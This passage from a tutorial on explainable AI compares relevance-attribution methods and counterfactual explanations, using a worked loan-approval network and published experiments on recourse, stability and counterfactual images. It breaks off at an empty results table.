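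Gu and colleagues also replaced a 9 × 9 pixel patch around the most relevant point with average pixel values and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell.

| Method that chose the patch | Fall in AlexNet | Fall in VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
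| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP does better than LRP on both networks, but only slightly on VGG16. Guided backpropagation does best on VGG16, though Adebayo and colleagues found it to be largely independent of the network's weights. The test may therefore measure how well a method finds the main object more than how well it finds what distinguishes the object's class. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps for similar classes still look similar.

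Neither version helps the loan applicant. For approval, the ordinary α1β0 map gives +1 to accounts and the first opposite map gives +1 to debt. The difference is +1 for accounts and −1 for debt, and the last step removes debt because it is negative. In the second version, the reversed weights make h2 the only unit that counts positively, and h2 also gets its input from accounts. Both maps therefore give +1 to accounts and cancel, leaving the explanation blank. Because the two maps have equal totals, their difference always sums to zero before the last step, so it cannot show how far the applicant is from approval.

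Blank results occur in image classifiers too. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes how penalising the other classes equally can reduce a unit's relevance to zero. Its alternative starts from the gradient of the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, so it penalises each of the other classes in proportion to its probability. According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), which proposes a competing method, both techniques often remove important parts of the target object and sometimes all of it.

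In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues tested whether the difference between two ordinary explanations can answer the question "why not class B?". For handwritten digits, they subtracted the map for one class from the map for another with 400 different weightings. They applied each difference to the image and averaged those that lowered the probability of the predicted class and raised that of the other. Even after this selection, they judged the results poor for LRP, LIME and Grad-CAM (which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network). For a 3 that might have been an 8, they considered only their own method, which searches for a changed image, to be correct. They made these judgments by eye on a handful of pictures, and were comparing rival methods with their own.

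Their experiment with a planted fault is stronger evidence. They trained a network on digits in which every 8 had a grey square in the top left corner. The network then recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s, and classified 77% of other digits as 8s when the square was present. A digit without the square is like the applicant without savings. When used to explain why the network did not classify such a digit as an 8, neither LIME nor Grad-CAM showed that adding the square would have changed the result.

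Subtraction can also be done inside the network. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) train a small linear classifier to separate the hidden activity typical of one class from that of another, then show image crops that represent the difference. Their crops for "Alaskan malamute" alone were not very specific. When they stitched these crops together and gave them to the network, it assigned a probability of only 0.14 to malamute and 0.37 to Eskimo dog. Crops chosen to contrast malamutes with Siberian huskies raised the malamute probability to 0.50.

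They also tested the direction by shifting the hidden activity towards the other class. That class's average probability rose from almost zero to 0.64 in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes, but only to 0.34 in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.26 in a ResNet-34. An applicant would still need to know which change to the inputs produces the shift.

### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

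Some attribution methods compare the input with an explicit baseline of one or more reference inputs. These methods can give savings a nonzero score even when the applicant has no savings.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

R_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here f is the output to be explained, in our case the margin. With a baseline of zero for every feature, the applicant's number of accounts goes from zero to three. The margin rises by 2 as the number goes from zero to two, then falls by 1 as it goes from two to three, so accounts get a score of +1.

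SHAP starts with all features at their baseline values and switches them to the applicant's values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature switches, averaged over every possible order. If the baseline is a set of people, SHAP also averages over them. In the loan network, the effects of accounts, debt and savings on the margin add up, so the order makes no difference and SHAP gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

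| Baseline | Accounts | Debt | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | +1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average past applicant (2 of each) | −1 | +0.5 | −4 | −4.5 |
| The two approved neighbours | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The total is the applicant's margin minus the average margin of the baseline. The average past applicant has savings of 2, so the applicant's lack of savings now gets the largest score. Debt gets a positive score because the applicant owes less than average. The comparison is correct, but an applicant could easily conclude that they can ignore their debt, when repaying part of it would be enough.

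The last row uses the two neighbours from the previous section, one with a debt of 0.9 and the other with savings of 0.3. This explanation is the most useful of the three because it shows the two differences that matter. It leaves out closing an account because neither neighbour has fewer accounts.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) propose this kind of baseline in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*. They use the 100 people in the training data who are most similar to the applicant and received the other decision. A SHAP score doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature, so they add an arrow for each feature that points from the applicant's value to the average among those 100 people. For our applicant and the two neighbours, the arrows point towards less debt and more savings.

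To compare explanations, they simulated applicants who change only the highest-scoring features, in the direction of the arrows, until the decision changes. They considered an explanation better if it required a smaller change, measured by how far the applicant moves in the ranking of all people on each feature. They tested models built from decision trees on two credit datasets and one wine dataset, with up to 4,000 unfavourable decisions from each. On all three datasets, their method won more often than it lost against SHAP with three standard baselines, and its lead tended to grow with the number of features the applicant could change.

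This is good evidence that the method as a whole helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the baseline from that of the arrows. The standard versions of SHAP gave each feature the same arrow for everybody, based on correlations in the training data, while the new method used arrows specific to each person. Some of the improvement may come from the arrows alone. The users were also simulated, and Albini and colleagues say that how real people would act on an explanation is very hard to predict.

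The method also has to find approved people before it can calculate scores, so an applicant might reasonably ask to see one of those people's figures instead. Albini and colleagues reply that a single example doesn't let applicants choose a change that suits them, while a long list of examples is hard to take in. On this view, the scores summarize many possible corrections.

### Two networks with the same scores

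*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, is about attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

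Linearity and completeness are enough to determine the scores in the loan network. By linearity, we can consider the effect of accounts alone, which is 0 at no accounts, 2 at two and 1 at three. By completeness, the score for accounts is the effect at three minus the effect at the baseline, which is 1 − 0 = +1 if the baseline is zero accounts. This calculation does not depend on whether the effect is rising or falling at three accounts, which is what the applicant needs to know.

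Suppose a second bank's network differs only in that every account always adds a third of a point to the approval score. The effect is again 0 at no accounts and 1 at three, so the applicant gets the same scores from both banks: +1 for accounts, −1.5 for debt and 0 for savings. The applicant could get the loan from the first bank by closing one account, but would have to open two more to get it from the second. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the applicant should close an account or open more.

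Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a network with both. The proof keeps the network's behaviour near the input and changes it further away, where the baseline lies, until the feature has the required score. It assumes that the baseline is at least partly outside the neighbourhood where the behaviour is kept, and that the type of model is flexible enough for such changes, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

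Their main theorem expresses the consequence as a statistical test. A user looks at the scores and decides between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. Specificity is the user's chance of being right if the first possibility is true, and sensitivity is the chance if the second is true, each for the network on which the user does worst. For every complete and linear method,

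specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves this, with 0.5 for both. The limit also applies when a user wants to know whether a feature matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of survival. A Shapley value of zero does not justify that conclusion.

Layer-wise relevance propagation falls outside the theorem, which is about methods whose scores depend only on the function that the network computes. LRP scores can also depend on how the network computes it. For the inputs allowed here, we can rewrite the approval score as

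2 − ReLU(u − 2) − ReLU(2 − u) + ReLU(2v)

This gives the same number for every applicant. If the α1β0 rule counts constants, it now passes the whole score of 1 to the constant 2, the only positive term. Accounts receive 0, compared with +1 in the original network. LRP therefore escapes the theorem because it can give different explanations for two networks whose outputs match for every applicant, which should not reassure the applicant.

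The theorem also assumes that the user chooses the baseline without reference to the network. We infer that the theorem does not directly cover Albini and colleagues' method, because their baseline consists of people the model approved and so contains information about the model that the scores alone don't.

### How often the scores mislead

A theorem about the worst network doesn't show how often relevance scores mislead for ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider single-input models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that, at x = 1, the score from any complete and linear method has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models.

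The figure depends on the baseline more than the paper's statement of the result suggests. For n = 2, the slope at x = 1 is positive if a is above 0.5. If the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or +0.8, the score is positive only if a is above 2.78, so the signs disagree for about 31% of models. If the baseline is always +0.8, the score is positive if a is above 0.56, and the signs disagree for only about 2%, because this baseline is much closer to x = 1 and its score is closer to measuring the slope there. Both baselines meet the paper's condition that the average of xⁿ lies between 0.5 and 1. The 25% to 50% range holds for baselines whose average is zero.

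The experiments are more informative about networks in use. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and examined 20 test examples per dataset. For each feature they considered, they computed the network's output at 20 values within 10% of the feature's range on either side of the current value. This showed whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output on average. They checked how well the score predicted which one did, using 40 thresholds for what counted as a high score.

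SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On some tabular datasets, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (the average gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its lowest value than with one that set every feature to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues say that without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model, there is no way to know in advance which method or baseline will work.

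The image results may understate how useful heatmaps are, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature. People normally look at whole regions, and a heatmap could show the right region while being wrong about most individual pixels. The tabular results are closer to the applicant's situation, and they suggest that someone who wants to know the effect of a small change should look at the gradient before SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature, while complete and linear methods offer no such guarantee. The change an applicant needs may be too large for this guarantee to apply.

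### Similar applicants and opposite advice

The second limit is that giving similar people similar explanations can conflict with recourse, as Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove. Many researchers want this stability, and Montavon and colleagues counted sudden jumps in relevance as a fault.

"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" calls a method recourse sensitive if, for every person who has a good enough result within reach, moving in the direction its scores give leads to one. The method need not give the right distance, and if several directions work, it may give any of them. For people who can't reach a good enough result, it may give any scores. The paper calls a method robust if its scores change continuously with the input, and shows that for some continuous functions, no method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

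Their simplest example is f(x) = x², where a person wants to raise f by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Anyone at −0.75 or above can succeed by moving right, and anyone at 0.75 or below can succeed by moving left. Below −0.75 only moving left works, so the score must be negative there, and above 0.75 it must be positive. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. A score of zero gives no direction, even though a person at that point could succeed by moving either way.

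The same thing can happen with Cheon and colleagues' credit model, which approved an applicant who used less than 50.4% of their available credit, or between 65.1% and 67.7%. Suppose applicants differ only in how much credit they use, and can change only that, by up to 10 percentage points. An applicant at 52% has to use less, one at 64% has to use more, and one at 58% can do either. A continuous score must be zero for someone between 52% and 64%. If applicants could move by only 5 points, the one at 58% could not get approved and a zero there would do no harm, so the conflict depends on what people can do as well as on the model.

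Fokkema and colleagues also built a practical example, inspired by van Erven's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their system accepts a profile picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. It squares the difference, so either may be brighter. They applied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP to 53 grey pictures. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods correctly indicated that the person should be lighter and the background darker.

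For another rejected picture, each method gave every pixel the same score. The score was zero for the gradient methods, large and positive for LIME when it was given the pixels that belonged to the person, and tiny and negative for SHAP. None of these maps helps, because making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged. The owner could have fixed the picture by either darkening or lightening the background.

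The loan network avoids the conflict because its approved region is convex for the inputs allowed here, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that when the approved region is convex, a method that points from each person to the nearest approved input is both recourse sensitive and robust. The loan network's region is convex because the margin rises linearly with savings, falls linearly with debt, and has a single peak in accounts.

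The scores for three applicants with a debt of 3 and no savings show how the advice changes.

| Accounts now | Change in accounts | Change in debt | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

The advice on accounts passes smoothly through zero, whereas the gradient jumps from +1 to −1 at two accounts. The applicant with two accounts still has a direction to follow, because changes to debt and savings also help. But the method meets both requirements because its scores, though labelled as attributions, are corrections: the changes that would take each applicant to the nearest approved input.

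Convexity also matters for Albini and colleagues' arrows, which point towards an average of approved people. The loan network would approve the average of several approved applications. Cheon and colleagues' model approves two otherwise identical people who use 50% and 66% of their credit, but refuses their average, 58%. If these two people were the baseline, someone at 58% would get no arrow because they are already at the average.

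Fokkema and colleagues' proof does not depend on how a method computes its scores, and a ReLU network can exactly represent the function it constructs. We therefore infer that the proof also applies to versions of LRP. One reason for preferring α1β0 to the basic rule is that its scores change continuously with the input. To the extent that they do, there must be networks on which α1β0 fails to give some people a workable direction. Sudden jumps in the scores do not guarantee recourse either, since the basic rule has them and still gives savings a score of zero.

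It is debatable how much robustness matters to an applicant. If someone using 57.9% of their credit is told to use less, and someone using 58.1% is told to use more, both have received advice that works. Fokkema and colleagues agree that recourse comes first when it conflicts with robustness, though they consider it undesirable for explanations to change abruptly without need. They also warn against dismissing the problem as rare. The points where the nearest approved input switches may take up no volume, but people near each of them have close neighbours who get very different advice.

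### Ways around the limits

One solution Fokkema and colleagues suggest is to give people a set of directions instead of one. The applicant at 58% would learn that they can go below 50.4% or into the range from 65.1% to 67.7%. As the applicant's figure changes, an option may become easier or harder to reach, but the advice doesn't have to switch suddenly from one to the other. The person with the grey picture would learn that they can make the background lighter or darker. The drawback is a longer explanation, which could become hard to use when many features can change together.

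Another suggestion is to explain the model in terms of more abstract features for which it is linear. In the loan network, we can replace the number of accounts with its distance from two. The margin is then

2 − (distance from two accounts) − debt + 2 · savings

for every allowed applicant. The score for the new feature never changes sign, and the advice to move closer to two accounts is always in the right direction. This works because we can see the whole network. For a large network, someone would first have to find suitable features, and the people affected would have to understand them and know how to change them.

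*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all give weight to suppressor variables, which are features with no statistical link to the outcome the model predicts. This happens even with a linear model. Suppose repayment depends on a person's regular salary, but the bank records only total income and how much of it was a bonus, which varies at random. A good linear model would subtract the bonus from the income, so the bonus would have a large negative weight even though people with large bonuses repay as often as others.

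That weight is correct for an applicant who only wants to change the prediction, since a smaller recorded bonus would raise the score if total income stayed the same. The weight does not mean that bonuses make people less likely to repay. The same paper lists counterfactual explanations among the methods with this property, so switching to corrections would not remove it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what the user wants to know and then query the model about it. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L per unit. They can try n random values in that range and answer yes if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This test never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability

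1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries are enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 are needed for ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might be.

A lender can easily run that many queries, but a refused applicant usually can't run any. For the loan network, even a few well-chosen queries would be more useful than the scores. If the bank changed the number of accounts in this applicant's application to four, then two, then one, it would get a refusal, an approval and a refusal.

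## What do explanations that state a change provide, and what do they cost?

"With savings of 0.3, you would have got the loan" gives the refused applicant a feature to change, a direction and an amount. The bank can check the statement by running the network once. Zhang and colleagues compute ranges of such changes for ReLU networks, while Wachter and colleagues look for single altered inputs and need to know much less about the model. Both have to decide which changes count as small and which are possible, because these can't be determined from the network.

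### Minimal, stable and symbolic corrections

Zhang and colleagues want corrections to be minimal, stable and symbolic. A minimal correction is the smallest one that works. They measure its size by adding up the changes to the individual features. For the mortgage network, they first divide each change by the feature's range.

A correction is stable with radius e if every input within a distance e of the corrected one also gets the desired class. Zhang and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant to lower their debt-to-income ratio by 10%. Six months later the applicant returns with a ratio 11% lower, and the bank refuses again because the reduction isn't exactly 10%. A network can behave like this because an approved input may be surrounded by rejected ones.

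A symbolic correction is a connected set of corrections, for example any ratio between 20% and 30%. Such a set is especially useful when one feature is an interest rate, which varies between applications and which the applicant may not be able to choose.

If the loan applicant can change only savings, any amount above 0.25 gets the loan. An amount just above 0.25 is minimal but not stable, since a small withdrawal would undo it. With a radius of 0.1, the centre of the nearest stable correction is just above 0.35, so the applicant still gets the loan if savings fall by 0.1. If the applicant can change only the number of accounts, the network approves the loan for values between 1.5 and 2.5, and the nearest stable centre is just below 2.4. With a radius of 0.5, no correction through accounts alone would be stable, because the approved range is too narrow.

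### How POLARIS finds a range of corrections

Zhang and colleagues' tool, POLARIS, uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Suppose the applicant can change accounts and savings, while debt stays at 1.5.

POLARIS first looks for a single correction, using a method borrowed from research on adversarial examples. At each step it changes only the feature the network responds to most strongly. Here that feature is savings, which POLARIS raises until they are just above 0.25 and the network approves.

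It then records which ReLU units are active at this point. All three hidden units are, and for every other input with the same pattern the class scores follow the same linear formulas. Two inequalities therefore describe all the approved inputs with this pattern:

accounts > 2 and 2 · savings > accounts − 2.5

Zhang and colleagues call this set a verified linear region because every input in it is certain to get the wanted class. A linear programming solver, which is software for problems made of linear inequalities, can check such a region without testing each point.

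POLARIS next looks for adjoining regions by switching one unit at a time. Switching off h2 leads to applicants with fewer than two accounts, whom the network approves if 2 · savings > 1.5 − accounts. The two regions meet at exactly two accounts, where the network approves applicants with any amount of savings. POLARIS has to check this border because two neighbouring regions can each contain approved inputs that don't connect. If the border contains an approved input, they do connect, since the output of a ReLU network has no jumps. The other two hidden units can't switch off here, so the search ends. In a larger network, it continues from each new region until it finds no more or reaches a limit.

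Finally, POLARIS fits a simple shape, such as a triangle or a box, inside the regions. It starts with a small shape and moves the corners or sides outwards as long as the shape stays inside the regions. In our example, one such box is "one to three accounts, with savings above 0.25", up to any limit the bank sets for savings. The box is easy to read, but it leaves out the applicant with two accounts and no savings, whom the network would also approve.

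POLARIS repeats this for each permitted combination of features and returns the set with the nearest stable centre. Any correction in the set is certain to work on the network. But the search may have missed a smaller one, and a failed search does not prove that no stable correction exists.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested POLARIS on three networks, using 100 rejected inputs for each. One network predicts mortgage defaults, one predicts whether a program can prove a theorem efficiently, and one judges whether a drawing is an accurate copy of a particular cat.

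| | Mortgages | Theorem proving | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 1,000 | 800 | 4,096 |
| Input features | 21 | 51 | 512 |
| Features that can change together | 2 | 2 | up to 20 |
| Inputs with a stable correction | 85 | 81 | 75 |
| Average time per input | about 20 minutes | about 2 minutes | about 13 minutes |

In the remaining cases, POLARIS either found only unstable corrections, which it discards, or failed to find a first correction.

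Most of the computing time goes into setting up problems for the solver. For mortgages, setting one up takes about 60 milliseconds and solving it takes about 1, so Zhang and colleagues expect a better implementation to be faster. The number of feature combinations is harder to reduce. They let five mortgage features change, which gives ten pairs. All 21 features would give 210 pairs and 1,330 combinations of three. For drawings, they avoided trying every combination by having another network suggest where to add lines.

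For one mortgage application, raising the limit on the number of regions from 100 to 2,000 made the final set of corrections almost nine times larger, but the search took about 28 minutes instead of two.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the corrections are often small enough to act on. This is true for some applicants, including one who only needed to reduce the ratio of the loan to the property's value by 0.0076. But the average mortgage correction was equivalent to lowering the debt-to-income ratio by 19.5 percentage points. Someone who earns 5,000 a month would have to cut their monthly debt payments by 975 to do that. The applicant with the largest correction would in most cases have had to raise their credit score by 100 points.

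The same average distance could also mean an interest rate about 3 percentage points higher, and some corrections do lean towards a higher rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the subprime crisis, when lenders approved loans at irrationally low rates and many borrowers later defaulted. If so, the network has learned to associate low rates with bad loans. On a loan of 200,000, three more points would add about 6,000 to the first year's interest and make the loan harder to repay. The correction would still change the network's prediction, which is all that POLARIS guarantees.

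The mortgage network is also a weak basis for advice. Zhang and colleagues trained it to detect 90% of defaults, and its precision is only 6%, so about 94 of every 100 applicants it flags would not have defaulted. Most refused applicants would therefore be changing their finances in response to a mistaken prediction, and might do better to contest it.

### How the measure of distance selects the answer

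Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year but would have got it on £45,000. To find such an alternative, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the model's output for it, y′ the output the person wants, and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises the difference between f(x′) and y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and x. The algorithm solves for x′, increases λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. An optimiser that can train the model can usually solve this problem too, because the calculation is similar, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

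For d they suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the median for that feature, and adding up the results. A change therefore adds little to d if the feature varies a lot, and minimising the sum tends to change few features.

The loan network shows how much depends on this choice. Let f be the margin and y′ a margin of 0.1.

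| Measure of distance | Accounts | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum, all deviations 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Weighted sum, deviations 1, 2 and 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |

All three answers give exactly the wanted margin. The bank's choice of d determines which one the applicant sees, and an applicant told to repay debt can't tell that saving a little would also work. The deviations also come from other people's data, and wide variation in debt among past applicants doesn't make it easy for this one to repay.

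Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which their algorithm can produce by starting from different random inputs. A single counterfactual may depend on something the person can't change, even though a different change would also work. Giving several also reduces the problem that the nearest correction can switch abruptly between similar applicants. Someone still has to choose which ones to show and how many, a decision Wachter and colleagues leave to the circumstances of each case.

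Their experiment with data on law students shows a different use. They trained a small network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes to each student's data would produce an average prediction. For one Black student, the changes were an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and a race of white instead of Black. Nobody can act on that, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, though, because it describes only some of the features the decision depends on.

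### Adversarial examples and impossible people

One objection is that researchers also make adversarial examples by searching for the smallest edit that changes the class. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and describe the definition of an adversarial perturbation in DeepFool, a well-known attack, as essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". They reply that the standard attacks make small changes to many features, and that a better distance measure, which favours changing only a few, gives results people can read. For photographs, they say more research is needed before counterfactuals can serve as reliable explanations.

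Zhang and colleagues instead ask the user to set a minimum size and discard any smaller correction as adversarial. This works if people can reliably tell large changes from small ones. But a network may also respond for no good reason to a change that people do notice, and the threshold would not discard it. For a loan, a very small correction can be genuine, as it was for the applicant who was 0.0076 away from approval.

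The altered input may also describe a person who could not exist. When Wachter and colleagues' search used the sum of squared changes, it gave students a race of 0.3 or −1.0, although the data used only 0 and 1. When they fixed race at one of these two values, one student's counterfactual required an implausible grade average of 8.4. Normalising the features brought the grades back into a plausible range. For a later example on diabetes, they limited each feature to the values in the training data. Such limits apply to one feature at a time. They would not exclude a twenty-year-old with thirty years of credit history, because both values occur separately in the data.

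### When changing one feature changes another

Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual holds all other variables constant. Someone who acts on a counterfactual can't always keep the other variables constant, because changing one feature may change others.

Suppose the loan applicant can save only by delaying repayments, so that each unit of savings adds one unit of debt. The bank has told them, correctly if their debt stays the same, that savings of 0.3 would be enough. They save 0.3, and their debt rises to 1.8. The approval score is now 1.6, below the refusal score of 1.8, so the bank refuses again. They would have needed savings above 0.5. A link between features can also make the required change smaller. If each closed account also reduced debt by 0.4, perhaps because the applicant paid fewer fees, closing about 0.36 of an account would be enough instead of 0.5.

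A causal model can take such links into account. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the standard three-step procedure for this. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a background term that covers everything else. In our example the function is

debt = background + savings

We first infer the background from what we observe. With no savings and a debt of 1.5, the background must be 1.5. Next, we set savings to 0.3. We then keep the background fixed and recalculate whatever depends on savings, which gives a debt of 1.8. Only then would we run the network to get a decision.

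The functions are hard to know. Suppose that in the bank's records, people with more savings tend to have more debt. Saving may delay repayment, or people with high incomes may both save and borrow more. In the second case, this applicant could save more without affecting their debt. The records might look the same in both cases. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that, for images too, counterfactual distributions cannot be computed from correlations alone. Several generators can produce the same distribution of images but give different results for how an image would look if one attribute had been different.

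Wachter and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out causal models: accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to a lay audience, and people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debt as too high, correcting that entry doesn't change the applicant's savings, so treating the features as independent is appropriate.

The second reason is convincing for errors but not for advice. In Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example, the network's risk score for one woman would have been 0.51 if her serum insulin had been 154.3. She can't set her insulin directly, and whatever she does to change it is likely to affect other measurements that the network uses. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model may help medical professionals choose an intervention.

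Changing the input is different from changing the world. A correction is certain to work if the applicant arrives with exactly the corrected numbers, but POLARIS doesn't show whether a given action will produce those numbers either. Its ranges help a little, since an applicant whose debt rises slightly may still be inside one. However, the range has to include debt, and it often won't because only two features can change at a time.

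### When the bank changes its model

Acting on advice takes time, and if the bank retrains its network in the meantime, an applicant who has spent months saving as advised may still be refused. The refusal wouldn't make the explanation false, because Wachter and colleagues aim only to state what would give the desired result under the current model.

Stability gives some protection if the network is later retrained. Suppose retraining lowers the weight of savings in h1 from 2 to 1.5, so this applicant needs savings above 0.33. Savings of 0.3 would lead to a second refusal, but the 0.36 suggested by the stable correction would get the loan. If the weight fell to 1, the applicant would need more than 0.5, and neither amount would be enough. Zhang and colleagues designed stability for small differences in the applicant's numbers, and it covers changes in the network only when they are also small.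 A larger radius would cover more of these changes, but the applicant would have to save more now. The bank could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would shift the risk from the applicant to the bank.

### Using class prototypes to guide the search

Class prototypes can help to find a counterfactual, even though they don't state one. Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST* describes a method for images of handwritten digits that minimises

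c · L_pred + β · L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto

L_pred pushes the prediction away from the original class. L₁ and L₂ keep the changes few and small. L_AE penalises images unlike the training data, and L_proto is the distance to the prototype of another class.

This prototype is the average code of real examples of the class, rather than an image produced by activation maximisation. The codes come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. By default, the search moves towards the nearest class other than the predicted one. An image of a 7 turns into a 9 within the first few steps, and later steps remove unnecessary changes. Users can also name the class they want, as the refused applicant would.

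The average can cover the whole class or only the k examples closest to the original. Seldon reports that with a small k the result looks more like the original and less like an average member of the new class. In the loan network, the two approved neighbours from earlier have a debt of 0.9 with no savings and a debt of 1.5 with savings of 0.3. The network approves their average, a debt of 1.2 with savings of 0.15, which the applicant could reach. The activation-maximisation prototype, with savings of 10, would be a poor guide by comparison.

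A prototype also saves queries when the analyst can see only the model's outputs and has to estimate gradients by changing one pixel at a time. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, each estimate takes 1,568 predictions. If a prototype provides the direction, the analyst can drop L_pred and make only one prediction per step, to check whether the class has changed.

### Counterfactual photographs

For photographs, the main difficulty is avoiding adversarial examples. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) start with a face that a classifier labels "not blond". Gradient ascent on the pixels raises the classifier's probability for "blond" to about 0.99 but adds only faint noise to the picture. They explain this by assuming that realistic images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. The gradient mostly points away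 from that surface.

Their remedy is to search in the coordinates of a generator. They train a normalizing flow, a network that converts images into codes and back without losing information. The search converts the original photograph x into its code z, and then repeats

z ← z + λ · ∂f_t(g(z))/∂z

until the classifier is 99% confident. Here g(z) is the image for the code z, f_t is the probability of the wanted class, and λ is the step size. It resembles the generator-based search for prototypes, except that it starts from a particular photograph and stops once the class has changed.

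With this method, the "blond" face really has lighter hair, while the features and background stay roughly the same. A chest X-ray that the classifier labels healthy acquires what looks like an enlarged heart. Whether these changes are smaller than adversarial ones again depends on how distance is measured. On the face images, the average adversarial change is much smaller in pixels (2.8, compared with 19.1 for this method) but larger in the flow's coordinates (474, compared with 138).

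Dombrowski and colleagues also tested the altered images on simpler classifiers that they had trained separately. These classifiers assigned the counterfactuals to the new class much more often than they did the adversarial examples. This supports the claim that the counterfactual changes are meaningful, but an explanation should also expose mistakes peculiar to one classifier, which other classifiers may not share.

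Flows need a lot of memory for large images. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also used generators that can only approximately reconstruct a given photograph. These work at a resolution of 1024 × 1024, but can lose details such as a raised arm or change the background before the search starts. A viewer could mistake these errors for part of the explanation.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a counterfactual explanation needs more than realism and small changes. A classifier can also respond to meaningless variations among realistic images, so a realistic counterfactual may still be adversarial. They want explanations to reflect the main ways the classifier responds, change few recognisable features, and include different alternatives. (Montavon, the first author of the tutorial on prototypes and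 relevance scores, is also an author of this paper.)

Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) first trains a second network to imitate the classifier with smoother gradients, then follows those gradients. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, keeps the results realistic. After each step, SCE restores the original pixels in parts of the image that don't need to change. To get a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes it made in the first. If the first removed a person's bow tie, the second has to leave the bow tie on and might remove the hat.

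For a classifier of blond hair, SCE found that changing the hair colour altered the prediction, but so did changing how male or female the face looked. An engineer would want to know about the second effect, which a single counterfactual might not have revealed.

Bender and colleagues also measured whether the explanations help repair classifiers trained on data with a misleading cue, such as a copyright tag that usually appeared on smiling faces. A simulated user with perfect knowledge of the task received the counterfactuals and proposed new training data. The table shows the share of errors that retraining removed and how often each method changed the prediction. Each column for rivals gives the best result from three other methods.

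| Task and network | Errors removed, SCE | Errors removed, best rival | Prediction changed, SCE | Prediction changed, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
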